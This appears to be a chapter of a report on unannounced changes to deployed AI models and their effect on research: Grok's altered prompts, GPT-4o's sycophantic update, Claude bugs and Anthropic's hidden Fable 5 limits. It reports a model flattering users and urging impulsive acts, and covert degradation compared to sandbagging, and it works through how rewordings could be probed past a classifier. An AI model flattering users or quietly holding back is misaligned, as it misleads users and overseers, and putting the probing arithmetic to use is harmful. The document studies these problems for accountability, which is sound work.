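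### Grok's altered instructions

xAI deployed modified system prompts for Grok in three incidents in 2025, because of rogue employees or bad updates, according to Chauvin and colleagues. In the first, in February, Grok briefly censored sources that accused Elon Musk, who runs xAI, and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

The second incident is better documented. At about 3:15 a.m. on May 14, someone changed the instructions for the Grok account that replies to users on X, according to an xAI statement in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. Grok then brought up alleged violence against white people in South Africa in reply to questions about other things. Heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reported that users noticed the problem first and that it lasted a few hours.

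xAI published its explanation within two days. It said that the change was unauthorized and had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever made it had got around the company's review process, and xAI had also blamed the February incident on an unauthorized change, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI promised stricter reviews, round-the-clock monitoring and public prompts on GitHub. It did not explain how the person had obtained such broad access.

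A study of Grok's political views that collected replies on X that morning would have measured the effect of the inserted instruction. Researchers can discard those replies, but they have to guess when the change began and ended. xAI gave the start time in Pacific Standard Time, although California was on daylight time in May, so the change may have begun at either 10:15 or 11:15 UTC. The statement gives no end time. It mentions only the reply account on X, so results from xAI's API are probably unaffected.

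That week, Grok also questioned the historical consensus on the number of people killed in the Holocaust, which the explanation didn't cover. When The Decoder published *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), xAI had not clarified whether the same change was responsible. The GitHub repository didn't prevent a third incident. In July, xAI blamed Grok's antisemitic posts on prompt text that was missing from the history it had published.

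### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

OpenAI began to roll out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI monitored usage and feedback for two days and had decided by Sunday that the behavior was unacceptable. It edited the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

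Someone who tested "GPT-4o" in ChatGPT every day that week could therefore have used the old model, the new model, and the new model with an emergency prompt. During the rollout and the rollback, two people could have been using different versions at the same time.

OpenAI's first explanation, on April 29, was mainly that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, according to the text in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a thread on its forum. Willison (2025), in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, called the explanation "relatively thin".

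Three days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained the change in much more detail. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, several scoring systems rate them, and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers, and included changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy. Outsiders cannot test this explanation without the withdrawn model.

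OpenAI also admitted that it had some warning. Its standard evaluations looked good and users in a small trial liked the model, but some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests specifically measured sycophancy. The company decided to trust the positive results and launch.

Any study of flattery, emotional support or delusions that used ChatGPT between April 24 and 29 needs re-examining, because its measurements may be accurate but describe a model that was available for less than a week. In the same account, OpenAI disclosed that it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in ChatGPT since May 2024. That is about one every ten weeks, so a study that ran for several months probably covered more than one version even if it avoided that week in April. OpenAI does not say whether the April update also reached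 API customers who used the alias that tracked ChatGPT's model.

OpenAI had not actively announced the April update because it expected the effects to be subtle, and it admitted that its release notes had contained too little information. It promised to announce future updates to ChatGPT's models, whether subtle or not. About a month later, it deployed the o4-mini snapshot described earlier without listing it in the release notes, and users learned of it only when OpenAI withdrew it.

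### Three infrastructure bugs at Anthropic

In August and early September 2025, three bugs degraded some of Claude's answers while its weights stayed the same. One bug sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. The other two disrupted how tokens were chosen. One could put Thai or Chinese characters into an English answer, and the other could make the software overlook the most probable token.

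The routing bug began on August 5 and at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. It worsened from August 29 and affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on August 31 (InfoQ, *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*, 2025).

Anthropic reported a more serious problem as its investigation continued. On September 9, in *Model output quality* (2025), a log on its status page, it reported two bugs, one of which had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. On September 12, it added that the second bug had also affected Claude Opus 3. Its technical report of September 17 described all three bugs and gave the 16% figure. A researcher who had read only the first notice would have trusted results from Opus 3 and underestimated the problem with Sonnet 4. The first notice came 35 days after the routing bug began, and the full report came 43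 days after it began. Anthropic said that detailed reports from users helped it find the bugs.

Anthropic had already reported that another fault that summer affected Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours, according to Willison (2025) in *Anthropic status*.

The routing bug's effect on a study depends heavily on when the study ran. Among 500 separate Sonnet 4 requests in early August, the bug would have affected about four, which could move a measured rate by at most 0.8 percentage points. In the worst hour, it would have affected about 80, enough to move the rate by up to 16 points. Longer conversations were at greater risk because once a request had reached the wrong server, the next ones in that conversation tended to go there too. Researchers who count each turn as a separate trial would therefore underestimate their margin of error.

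The share of requests that were misrouted also varied by platform. It peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI, according to *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), an unofficial summary of Anthropic's report. A group that tested Sonnet 4 through Vertex AI therefore has almost no results to recheck for this bug.

A bug that affects a small share of requests can still affect many users. About 30% of Claude Code's users had at least one request misrouted during the period. Even at the initial rate of 0.8%, someone who sent 45 unrelated requests had a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. Statistical monitoring that uses few requests can easily miss such a bug. One of the B3IT checks described in the previous section uses 15 requests, so in early August it would have had only an 11% chance of including a misrouted one.

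### Claude Code in March and April 2026

In early March 2026, users began to complain that Claude Code had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. The changes also affected Claude Cowork and the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, but not the API.

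On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long periods of thinking could make the program look frozen. It explained the change inside the program at the time, and most users kept the new default. On March 26, it introduced a feature meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once if a session had been idle for more than an hour. A bug made the deletion repeat on every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its actions, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction to keep text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail.

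The three changes overlapped:

| Dates in 2026 | What differed in Claude Code |
|---|---|
| March 4 to 25 | Medium effort by default |
| March 26 to April 7 | Medium effort by default, and lost reasoning after an idle hour |
| April 7 to 10 | Lost reasoning after an idle hour |
| April 10 to 16 | None of the three |
| April 16 to 20 | The limits on length |

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) pointed out that this explains why users disagreed about what was wrong. It also means that a researcher who used the default settings had only about six days without any of these problems between March 4 and April 20. Claude Opus 4.7 came out on April 16, the day the length limits took effect, so anyone who compared it in Claude Code with Opus 4.6 results from the week before would also have been comparing two system prompts.

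The length limits are a particular problem for studies of honesty. Suppose researchers measured how often Claude Code admits mistakes in its final message. A limit of about 100 words leaves less room for admissions, so the model could have seemed less honest for four days even if its honesty had not changed.

The version number of Claude Code is probably a better guide than the date to whether the reasoning bug affected an experiment. Anthropic fixed the bug in version 2.1.101, so a group that kept an older copy to hold its experiment constant may have kept the bug too.

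Anthropic was slow to confirm the problems users had noticed. At first it could not distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and neither its staff's use of the product nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. Two unrelated changes also made the reasoning bug harder to see. Anthropic had tested the length limits internally for several weeks without finding a problem. It found their effect only when it removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Outsiders could have run a similar experiment if Anthropic had published Claude Code's prompt.

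*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Willison, 2026) states that the complaints about Claude Code were "grounded in real problems". Anthropic has since promised to test every prompt change more broadly and to gradually roll out changes that might make the model less capable. Gradual rollouts limit the harm from a bad change, but they make research harder because two research groups that run the same test on the same day may have different versions.

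### The hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

The changes to Claude Code were mistakes or misjudged attempts at improvement, but Anthropic deliberately made some of Claude Fable 5's answers worse without telling the people who received them.

Anthropic released Claude Fable on June 9, 2026, with a 319-page system card. The next day, Willison (2026) quoted a passage from the card in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. In it, Anthropic wrote that it would limit Claude's effectiveness on requests aimed at "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models. It gave as examples systems for the first stage of training, infrastructure for training across many machines, and the design of AI chips. Users would see when requests about cybersecurity or biology went to another model, but the limits on frontier LLM development would "not be visible to the user".

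Anthropic named three methods as examples:

- **Prompt modification** changes the text that the model reads. The company could, for instance, add an instruction to keep technical answers general.
- **Steering vectors** change the model's internal calculations while it runs. At a given layer, the model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, $h$. The software adds another list, $v$, that corresponds to some trait, so that $h' = h + \alpha v$. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative value suppresses the trait.
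- **Parameter-efficient fine-tuning** trains a small number of weights, often new ones, and leaves the rest of the model alone. LoRA, mentioned in the previous section, is one example. A server can attach the new weights for certain requests and leave them off for others.

These methods change, respectively, the added text $A$, the inference code $I$ and the effective weights $W$ in the first section's formula. Anthropic did not say which it used. If it used the third, two requests to the same model name could have run on different weights.

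Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, or three requests in 10,000, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. For those organizations, the share could have been far higher. If they accounted for 0.1% of all traffic and received all the altered answers, Anthropic would have altered

$$\frac{0.0003}{0.001}=30\%$$

of their requests. If they were heavy users with 1% of all traffic, the figure would be 3%. AI safety groups that train or modify models could easily have been among them.

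### What critics objected to

The backlash began within hours. According to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, told his followers that it was "appalling" to lose access to the best models for his work in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that companies use safety to justify monopolistic behavior. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research and so gain more power over everyone else.

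Some of these objections concern who should have access to powerful AI and would apply equally to an open refusal, but the secrecy raised separate problems. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert accepted that Anthropic was entitled to its visible filters for cybersecurity and biology, even if they were frustrating. But he said that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him is "categorically misaligned AI", and that he could not trust Fable 5 for his work on building models. He asked why Anthropic had not simply used a classifier to send AI research requests to a weaker model.

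*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), a post by a safety researcher, gives the most detailed account of how the policy affected research. Users can report harmless requests that a visible filter has blocked, and the company can then correct the filter, but if the filter is hidden, users don't know there is anything to report. Anthropic could also have widened the filter without anyone outside the company noticing, because users would see only a general decline in quality. The boundary of "frontier LLM development" was also unclear. Many safety researchers train models or study their internals, and none of those the researcher spoke to could tell whether their work would trigger the limits, so they became very reluctant to use Fable 5.

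The post also compares the policy with sandbagging, in which a model appears to help while secretly holding back, one of the field's main fears. A researcher who tested Fable 5 for sandbagging on AI engineering tasks might have found it, but Anthropic's intervention would have caused it, not a goal the model had acquired in training.

Opinion was more divided on the restriction itself. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thought Anthropic had legitimate reasons for not wanting others to build frontier models with Fable 5, but called the hidden version of the restriction "a serious mistake".

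### Why the system card could not identify an altered answer

Anthropic disclosed the policy in the system card, though not prominently. Its launch post listed the areas covered by the new classifiers and promised to tell users whenever a request went to another model. It did not mention the fourth category. Even researchers who had read the system card closely could not have worked out which of their answers Anthropic had altered.

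Fable 5 still produced the answers, so the model name in the response would not have revealed the intervention, and there was no refusal or fallback to record. Anthropic did not publish the classifier's rules or say how much worse the altered answers would be. It wrote only that it expected the intervention to have minimal effects on the model's behavior apart from making it less effective at developing frontier models.

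Nor could researchers infer the intervention from a bad answer. Suppose a group gives Fable 5 a set of difficult training-code tasks. The model normally fails 40% of them, the hidden limits raise the failure rate to 80%, and the classifier flags 5% of the tasks. When the model fails a task, the chance that Anthropic had altered the answer is

$$\frac{0.05\times 0.80}{0.05\times 0.80+0.95\times 0.40}\approx 9.5\%$$

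So even a failure would be about ten times as likely to be ordinary as deliberate. If the classifier flagged 20% of the tasks, the figure would be 33%. The group wouldn't know which estimate was closer to the truth, because the 0.03% average covers everyone's traffic, most of which has nothing to do with training models.

Repeating the tasks would not have solved the problem, because the classifier would probably have flagged the same ones again. A comparison with Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights, might have revealed a difference, but only a few trusted partners had access to that model.

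The system card also reported that an early prototype of the limits, besides making answers less useful, caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in the model. Anthropic found no increase in apparent distress with the version it launched. Still, the prototype is a reason to doubt that such an intervention will affect only the skill it targets, and outsiders could not check the final version for other side effects.

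### The apology and the switch to visible fallback

Anthropic reversed the policy within about two days. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduced a longer statement on June 11, in which Anthropic said users should be able to see what safeguards are in place and why. Anthropic said it had chosen hidden safeguards because they let it release the model quickly with few false alarms, an argument discussed in the next section.

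From that week, flagged requests in the apps would visibly go to Claude Opus 4.8, as flagged cybersecurity and biology requests already did. API customers would receive a refusal with a reason and could have a fallback model answer instead. Lambert, who had asked for much the same solution, praised the quick change but said it did not fully restore the trust Anthropic had lost.

The visible version was less precise, and Anthropic warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers. A commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* soon ran into one while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The commenter said the work was of high quality and that only the notice had revealed the switch to Opus 4.8. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that a hidden change would have been hard to spot from the answers.

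Evaluators could measure the effect of the visible safeguards. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes two scores that Vals AI, a testing company, published for Fable 5 on a set of graduate-level science questions. The score was 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. Vals AI could report both because it knew which questions Fable 5 had refused, but nobody outside Anthropic could have made this comparison for the hidden limits.

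Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 on June 12, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, so the hidden limits lasted about three days at most. Results on AI engineering tasks from those days are in doubt, as is any training code that researchers wrote with the model's help. In its public statement, Anthropic gave no exact time for the switch and did not offer to tell affected customers which answers it had altered.

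Anthropic also rewrote the relevant part of the system card on June 11. It noted this in the list of changes at the front, but the revised passage describes only the visible safeguards and omits the 0.03% estimate and the three methods. Anyone interpreting a result from June 9 has to find the original wording in an old copy of the card or in posts by critics.

### How often behavior changes unannounced

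The five cases differ most in how long users waited for an explanation.

| Case | What changed | In effect | From the start of the change to a detailed explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, May 2025 | System prompt | A few hours on May 14 | 1 to 2 days |
| GPT-4o | Weights, then the system prompt | April 24 to 29, 2025 | 8 days |
| Claude infrastructure bugs | Routing and inference code | August 5 to about September 12, 2025 | 43 days |
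| Claude Code | Default effort, stored reasoning, system prompt | March 4 to April 20, 2026 | 50 days |
| Claude Fable 5 | Added text, inference code or weights | From June 9, 2026, for up to three days | Policy disclosed on the first day, but not which answers it affected |

The changes to Grok and GPT-4o were easy to recognize because Grok brought up South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and many people could see that ChatGPT was flattering them. Users of Claude needed many examples before they could make a convincing complaint, since a mediocre piece of code could just be bad luck. These few cases are suggestive at best, but it is plausible that still subtler changes are never explained.

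Companies published these detailed reports because of public complaints, so the reports are a biased sample of all changes. They overrepresent changes that visibly made a popular product worse for ordinary users. A change that made a model refuse slightly more often, or behave better only when its input looked like a test, would matter a lot to safety researchers but would probably attract few complaints. Companies also decide which problems deserve a full report. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes the company as saying that it does not "typically share this level of technical detail about our infrastructure" and had made an exception because of the scope and complexity of the bugs.

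The reports therefore give only a minimum count of 11 changes in about 16 months, made up of the three Grok incidents, the GPT-4o update, the three infrastructure bugs, the three changes to Claude Code and the limits on Fable 5. If companies publicly explained half of all such changes, the true number would be about 22, and if they explained one in 50, it would be about 550. Nothing in the reports shows which is closer, but 22 is hard to believe because many smaller changes, such as the classifier update of August 2026, appear only in help articles or release notes.

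The count is also a poor way to compare companies. Anthropic appears most often, but that may be because it publishes more detailed reports or its users are more likely to notice problems with code. Google's absence from the list does not show that Gemini was more stable.

Testing many models on a fixed schedule, whether or not anyone has complained, would give a better estimate. The hourly monitoring by Chauvin and colleagues came closest to this, but it needs log probabilities, which Anthropic's API does not return. The tests would also have to cover consumer apps and coding agents, since three of the five cases affected those products rather than the ordinary API.

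Sometimes a company is itself unaware of a change. Anthropic did not know about its routing bug in early August 2025, so even a changelog of every change it knew about would not have listed the bug until weeks later.

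## Why companies withhold details, and what rules require

Companies seldom say why they withhold a particular detail, so outsiders have had to infer most of their motives. Anthropic did not explain why it had hidden Claude Fable 5's limits on AI research until it dropped the policy. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 possible disclosures. OpenAI did not earn the point for publishing a system prompt and gave no reason for withholding it, according to its scorecard, Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*.

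### Anthropic's case for hidden safeguards

In the statement Willison reproduced, Anthropic argued that "visible safeguards can be probed" because someone who sees each block can reword the request until it gets through. The company therefore has to make a visible safeguard robust before release, which takes time. If users cannot see the blocks, the company can target a narrower set of requests and release the model quickly with "very few false positives".

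The argument has some force. Suppose someone wants forbidden help with building a rival model, and 2% of possible rewordings would get past the classifier. If every block is visible, finding one that works takes about 50 attempts on average. If the limits are hidden, the person has to judge whether a rewording worked from the quality of the answers. In the previous section's example, the model failed 40% of tasks normally and 80% with the limits on. The person could try ten tasks with each rewording and keep it if the model solved at least five. This would take about 600 requests instead of 50, and about two rewordings that hadn't got past the classifier would also pass the test.

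In this example, secrecy would make probing take about 12 times as much effort. That might stop a casual user, but not someone with an automated script. Researchers checking whether the limits affected their results face the same difficulty as the attacker, and they have less reason to expect hidden limits.

The claim about false positives is harder to assess, because only Anthropic could count them. Hidden false positives also do more harm, because a user who sees a block can try another model, but one who unknowingly receives a weakened answer may rely on it.

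The reversal partly tests Anthropic's case. Anthropic switched to visible blocks within about two days by reusing an existing fallback, so hiding the limits probably saved little engineering time. But it did expect visible blocks to produce more false positives. Goldman also quoted Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, as calling the launch safeguards "a little too trigger-happy", which supports the claim that visible filters released in a hurry tend to block too much.

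By late September, about 15 weeks later, Anthropic included its filter for AI development among those with "low volumes of false positives". This suggests that Anthropic could have had a visible and reasonably accurate filter if it had waited. However, a low volume of false positives does not necessarily mean a low error rate. If the visible filter blocked 0.03% of traffic, which was Anthropic's estimate for the hidden limits, and half of those blocks were mistakes, it would wrongly block only 1.5 requests in 10,000.

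Anthropic now also charges for blocked requests in its more accurate categories, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. In the example above, an attacker would have to pay for about 49 refusals to find one wording that works.

Anthropic's handling of other dangers also weakens its case. It made the cybersecurity and biology blocks visible from the start, although a successful attack in either area could do serious harm. The company may have had more time to strengthen those filters, but the possibility of probing alone evidently didn't lead it to hide them.

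### Disclosing that a filter acted

A company can tell users when a filter has acted without explaining how the filter works, as Anthropic now does in its API responses. These notices still help attackers learn which wordings get blocked. But they also let researchers exclude the affected answers, which they could not do with the hidden limits.

Companies have accepted a similar compromise on a more sensitive subject, the protection of model weights from theft. Eight of the 13 companies in the transparency index describe how they protect their weights. Wan and colleagues point out that these include Anthropic and Google, although both cite security as a reason to withhold other information. Evidently, these companies consider a general description of their defenses safe enough to publish. The comparison has limits, because attackers can't test the defenses against weight theft thousands of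 times a day through an API.

Security is a much weaker reason for withholding the date of a filter update. An attacker who knew the date would know when to retry old tricks, but could also find that out by trying them every week. For a researcher comparing results from March and June, the date may be the most important fact about the filter.

### Prompts, outputs and rivals

A company may withhold its system prompt to protect the work that went into it. Engineers can spend months finding instructions that make a model helpful, and a competitor could copy them in seconds. OpenAI has not given this reason, but it is plausible.

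Leaks greatly weaken the competitive argument for secrecy. Rivals can already read what appear to be tens of thousands of tokens of Claude's app instructions, and they can borrow ideas from a copy even if it has a few errors. Researchers need the exact text, its date and the chats it applied to, which a leak cannot reliably provide. Once a prompt has leaked, secrecy therefore keeps more from researchers than from competitors. Secrecy still protects future prompts and any sections that have not leaked.

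Some hidden text also contains little a rival would want. The apparent OpenAI instructions quoted in *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations* tell the model to be concise, engage warmly and avoid emojis unless someone asks for them. Prompts can lose their value quickly, as when Anthropic cut most of Claude Code's prompt for its newer models. Publishing prompts a few months late would protect most of their commercial value and still let researchers interpret older results.

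Companies have a stronger commercial reason to limit what their models return. In distillation, a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. The rival would learn much more from log probabilities and a full record of the reasoning than from the answers alone, so fear of distillation would explain why companies restrict both.

This is again mostly an inference. OpenAI gave a different reason for showing only summaries of o3's reasoning. It did not want to make "an unaligned chain of thought" directly visible to users. In other words, the raw reasoning may contain material that OpenAI would not allow in an answer. Anthropic's guide to refusals says its classifiers block requests to reproduce the model's reasoning, but does not say why.

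Distillation also requires far more data than an audit. The log probability test by Chauvin and colleagues uses one output token per check, so hourly checks would use 8,760 output tokens a year. A rival collecting a billion tokens of training data would need more than 100,000 times as many. A company could therefore return log probabilities for a small number of requests per customer without giving rivals much training data. The risk of distillation also doesn't justify withholding the date of a prompt edit or classifier update, since neither date helps anyone train a model.

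Anthropic acknowledges one commercial interest, saying that its filter for AI development covers help with competing models, which its commercial terms restrict. The Fable 5 system card argued that enforcing the restriction in software avoids helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms". Behnam Neyshabur, who previously co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, objected that concentrating such capabilities slows scientific progress. His objection applies whether or not the restriction is hidden. A visible refusal protects the same commercial interest, so this interest alone cannot explain why Anthropic chose secrecy.

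### Frequent updates and live experiments

Some parts of an AI product change too often for a conventional changelog. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) described a router that chose between a fast model and a reasoning model for each ChatGPT request. OpenAI continuously trained the router on signals such as when users switched models, which answers they preferred, and measured correctness. Once users reached their usage limits, ChatGPT switched to smaller versions of the models. Two people could therefore ask the same question on the same day and get answers from different models, even if OpenAI had not announced a change.

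A log of every adjustment to such a router would be nearly useless. Researchers do not need one if each response is labeled with the model that generated it, as Anthropic's API responses are after a fallback. They could then sort their results by model, though they still could not predict the router's next choice. A company could also announce the occasional change to what the router optimizes.

Companies often give a new version to a small share of users and compare their reactions with everyone else's. Telling users which version they have could spoil the comparison, because their expectations could influence their ratings. Google told the index that it may release a model first to internal testers and trusted outsiders, then to a small portion of its users, and may also stage the release by country and language.

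This is a good reason for temporary secrecy. Medical researchers also conceal who receives which treatment, but they reveal it when the trial ends. After an experiment, a company could likewise publish its dates and the share of users in each group. Safety researchers still would not know which version had produced a given answer, but they could estimate how much the experiment might have affected their results.

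### The cost of keeping records

Documentation takes staff time. Seven of the 23 companies that Wan and colleagues approached agreed to prepare a transparency report, down from 14 the year before. One that declined said its team was too busy. Another said this type of transparency was not appropriate for companies that sell mainly to businesses.

The scores contradict the second excuse. The three highest-scoring companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Business customers take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their products, so they have reason to ask for information.

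Lack of money does not explain much either. IBM scored 95 out of 100 for a model that it says cost about $10 million to build, and Writer scored 72 for one that cost about $7 million to $8 million. But both probably had less to document than OpenAI or Anthropic, which run consumer apps, coding agents and APIs for many models.

How much work disclosure takes depends on what the company has to write. Recording that something changed at a certain time should take little work, and companies often have the information already. Anthropic, for example, could date each of its changes to Claude Code to the day. Explaining how a change affects behavior takes much more work, and even weeks of testing can miss a problem, as happened with Claude Code's length limits. A company could reasonably say that it cannot evaluate every small update, but it could still log the date of each one.

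### Lawsuits and reputation

Disclosure can also create legal trouble. Wan and colleagues suggest that reporting a model's risks could increase a company's liability and invite lawsuits from people the model harms. They also think copyright cases discourage companies from describing their training data. Both are inferences, but they fit what companies publish. All 13 companies publish terms of use, which can help them in court, and 12 publish evaluations of their models' capabilities, which help sell the models. Only four evaluated risks before release and published the results with the model.

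A changelog could create legal risk for similar reasons. If a company wrote that it had made a chatbot less likely to encourage self-harm, a grieving family's lawyer would want to know how the earlier version behaved and when the company noticed the problem. Rule 407 of the U.S. Federal Rules of Evidence reduces this risk by generally preventing plaintiffs from using a later safety improvement to prove negligence or a product defect. But courts can still admit the improvement as evidence for other purposes, and the changelog entry might lead lawyers to internal documents.

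Companies sometimes disclose sensitive changes anyway. Anthropic published its new instructions on song lyrics days after news of a lawsuit over lyrics in its training data. Those instructions might help its defense by showing that it tries to prevent copying. Secrecy can also hurt a company's reputation, as Anthropic learned with Fable 5.

### What the rules cover

Governments have begun to require some disclosure, but mostly about a model at release. The table compares three sets of rules with the transparency index, which has no legal force.

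| Rule or scorecard | Changes after release | Added prompts and filters | Who can see the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Companies that sign the code update their documentation after relevant changes | Partly covered, mainly through the regulator's oversight | The regulator, and in part companies that build on the model |
| California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025 | A new report for a substantially modified frontier model | No requirement to publish the text of prompts or filter settings | The public, with redactions |
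| US federal procurement memo | Agencies should consider asking for updates | Agencies may ask about both | The agency that buys the model |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | One point for a changelog and one for a versioning policy | One point for a full system prompt, none for a record of filter updates | The public |

### The European Union

The EU AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the European Commission could not investigate or fine providers until August 2, 2026 (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). The Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and order corrective measures. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*,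 2026). Anthropic introduced and removed its hidden limits on Fable 5 in June, before these powers took effect.

Companies can sign a voluntary code of practice to help show that they comply. Its transparency chapter is dated July 10, 2025, according to *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policies. By late 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had signed the full code, xAI had signed part of it, and Meta had not signed. Signatories promise to keep their model documentation up to date and to provide relevant information to companies that build on the model, and to the Commission's AI Office on request, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

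Under the code, signatories update a standard form whenever relevant changes occur after release, including updates to the model, and keep old versions of the form for ten years after the model goes on the market (Kennedys' *Transparency, copyright, security*). Records for a model released in August 2025 should survive until August 2035, so a regulator could use them to investigate an old result even after the company has retired the model.

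It is less clear whether a change to a filter or hidden prompt counts as "relevant", because the form describes the model and not the whole service. Anthropic's biology classifier update of August 2026 did not change the model's weights, so it might not have required a new version. The code also has a separate safety chapter, under which developers of the most capable models report their safeguards to the AI Office. The regulator could therefore learn of major filter changes through those reports.

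A recent amendment made the AI Office solely responsible, from July 27, 2026, for overseeing AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The ChatGPT and Claude apps appear to fit that description, and companies apply much of the added text and filtering in such apps. But the AI Office may lack the staff to examine these additions closely. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that describes the office's projected staffing as inadequate and recommends at least 160 people for general-purpose models by 2030.

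Outside researchers gain little directly from these rules. A group that builds a product on a company's API might qualify for some of the documentation, but one that only sends test prompts probably would not. The code only encourages signatories to consider publishing what they document. The Act requires a public summary of a model's training data, but that will not help researchers explain why the model's refusal rate changed.

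### California and US federal agencies

As enacted in September 2025, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers of frontier models to publish a report when they release a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarize their risk assessments. An edited system prompt or a stricter filter would probably not count as a substantial modification, so a company could make either change without publishing a new report.

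The law allows companies to redact trade secrets and security details, but they have to describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. Readers can then at least tell that something is missing, much as they can with Anthropic's visible refusals.

US federal guidance for agencies that buy AI explicitly mentions system prompts. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) tells agencies how to carry out President Trump's order against ideological bias in language models. Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies. Agencies must always ask for an acceptable use policy, summary documents about the model, user guides and a way to give feedback.

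An agency that wants more assurance may also ask about system-level prompts and the types of output that safety filters restrict. When a reseller supplies the model, the agency can ask which prompts, classifiers or fine-tuning the reseller has added. Vought advises agencies to consider requiring updated disclosures when a vendor adds new features or components. These questions cover much of what a researcher would want to know, although Vought designed them to find political bias. He also tells agencies to avoid, where practicable, demanding model weights. The government thus treats weights as more sensitive than prompts, which a vendor might reasonably share with a customer.

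The memo required agencies to update their purchasing policies by March 11, 2026. The Energy Department issued mandatory requirements for documentation and contracts in May, according to its *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026). An article in Lawfare criticized the memo for letting vendors choose some of what they provide and evaluate themselves. It also called the treatment of existing contracts a "free pass", which is too strong, because agencies should add the new terms to existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before extending them. But "where practicable" leaves plenty of room for exceptions.

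The information goes to the agency that buys the model, and the memo does not require anyone to publish it. National security systems are exempt. The memo expires on December 11, 2027, unless the Office of Management and Budget decides otherwise.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The transparency index is public, but companies can ignore it. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, presents the December 2025 edition, in which the average score fell to about 41 out of 100, from 58 in 2024. The drop doesn't necessarily mean that companies became that much more secretive, because the researchers replaced 55 of the 100 indicators and made others stricter. Wan and colleagues give Anthropic's score as 46 in one passage and 43 in another, and OpenAI's as 35.

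Several indicators bear directly on API research:

| Indicator | What earns the point | OpenAI's score |
|---|---|---|
| Changelog | A version-by-version record of features, fixes or improvements | 1 |
| Versioning | An explanation of how the company labels, updates and retires versions | 1 |
| System prompt | The full text for at least one product or service, and when it applies | 0 |
| Quantization | The numerical precision of the model in each of its five main channels | 0 |
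| Researcher credits | How researchers apply for free access, the selection criteria and the time to a decision | 0 |

All 13 companies received the point for having a changelog, but the point doesn't show that a changelog is complete. OpenAI said in its submission that its release notes cover "every model update", and the scorers accepted them as sufficient. But in June 2025, at about the time companies were preparing their submissions, OpenAI released and withdrew the o4-mini snapshot that it had not listed.

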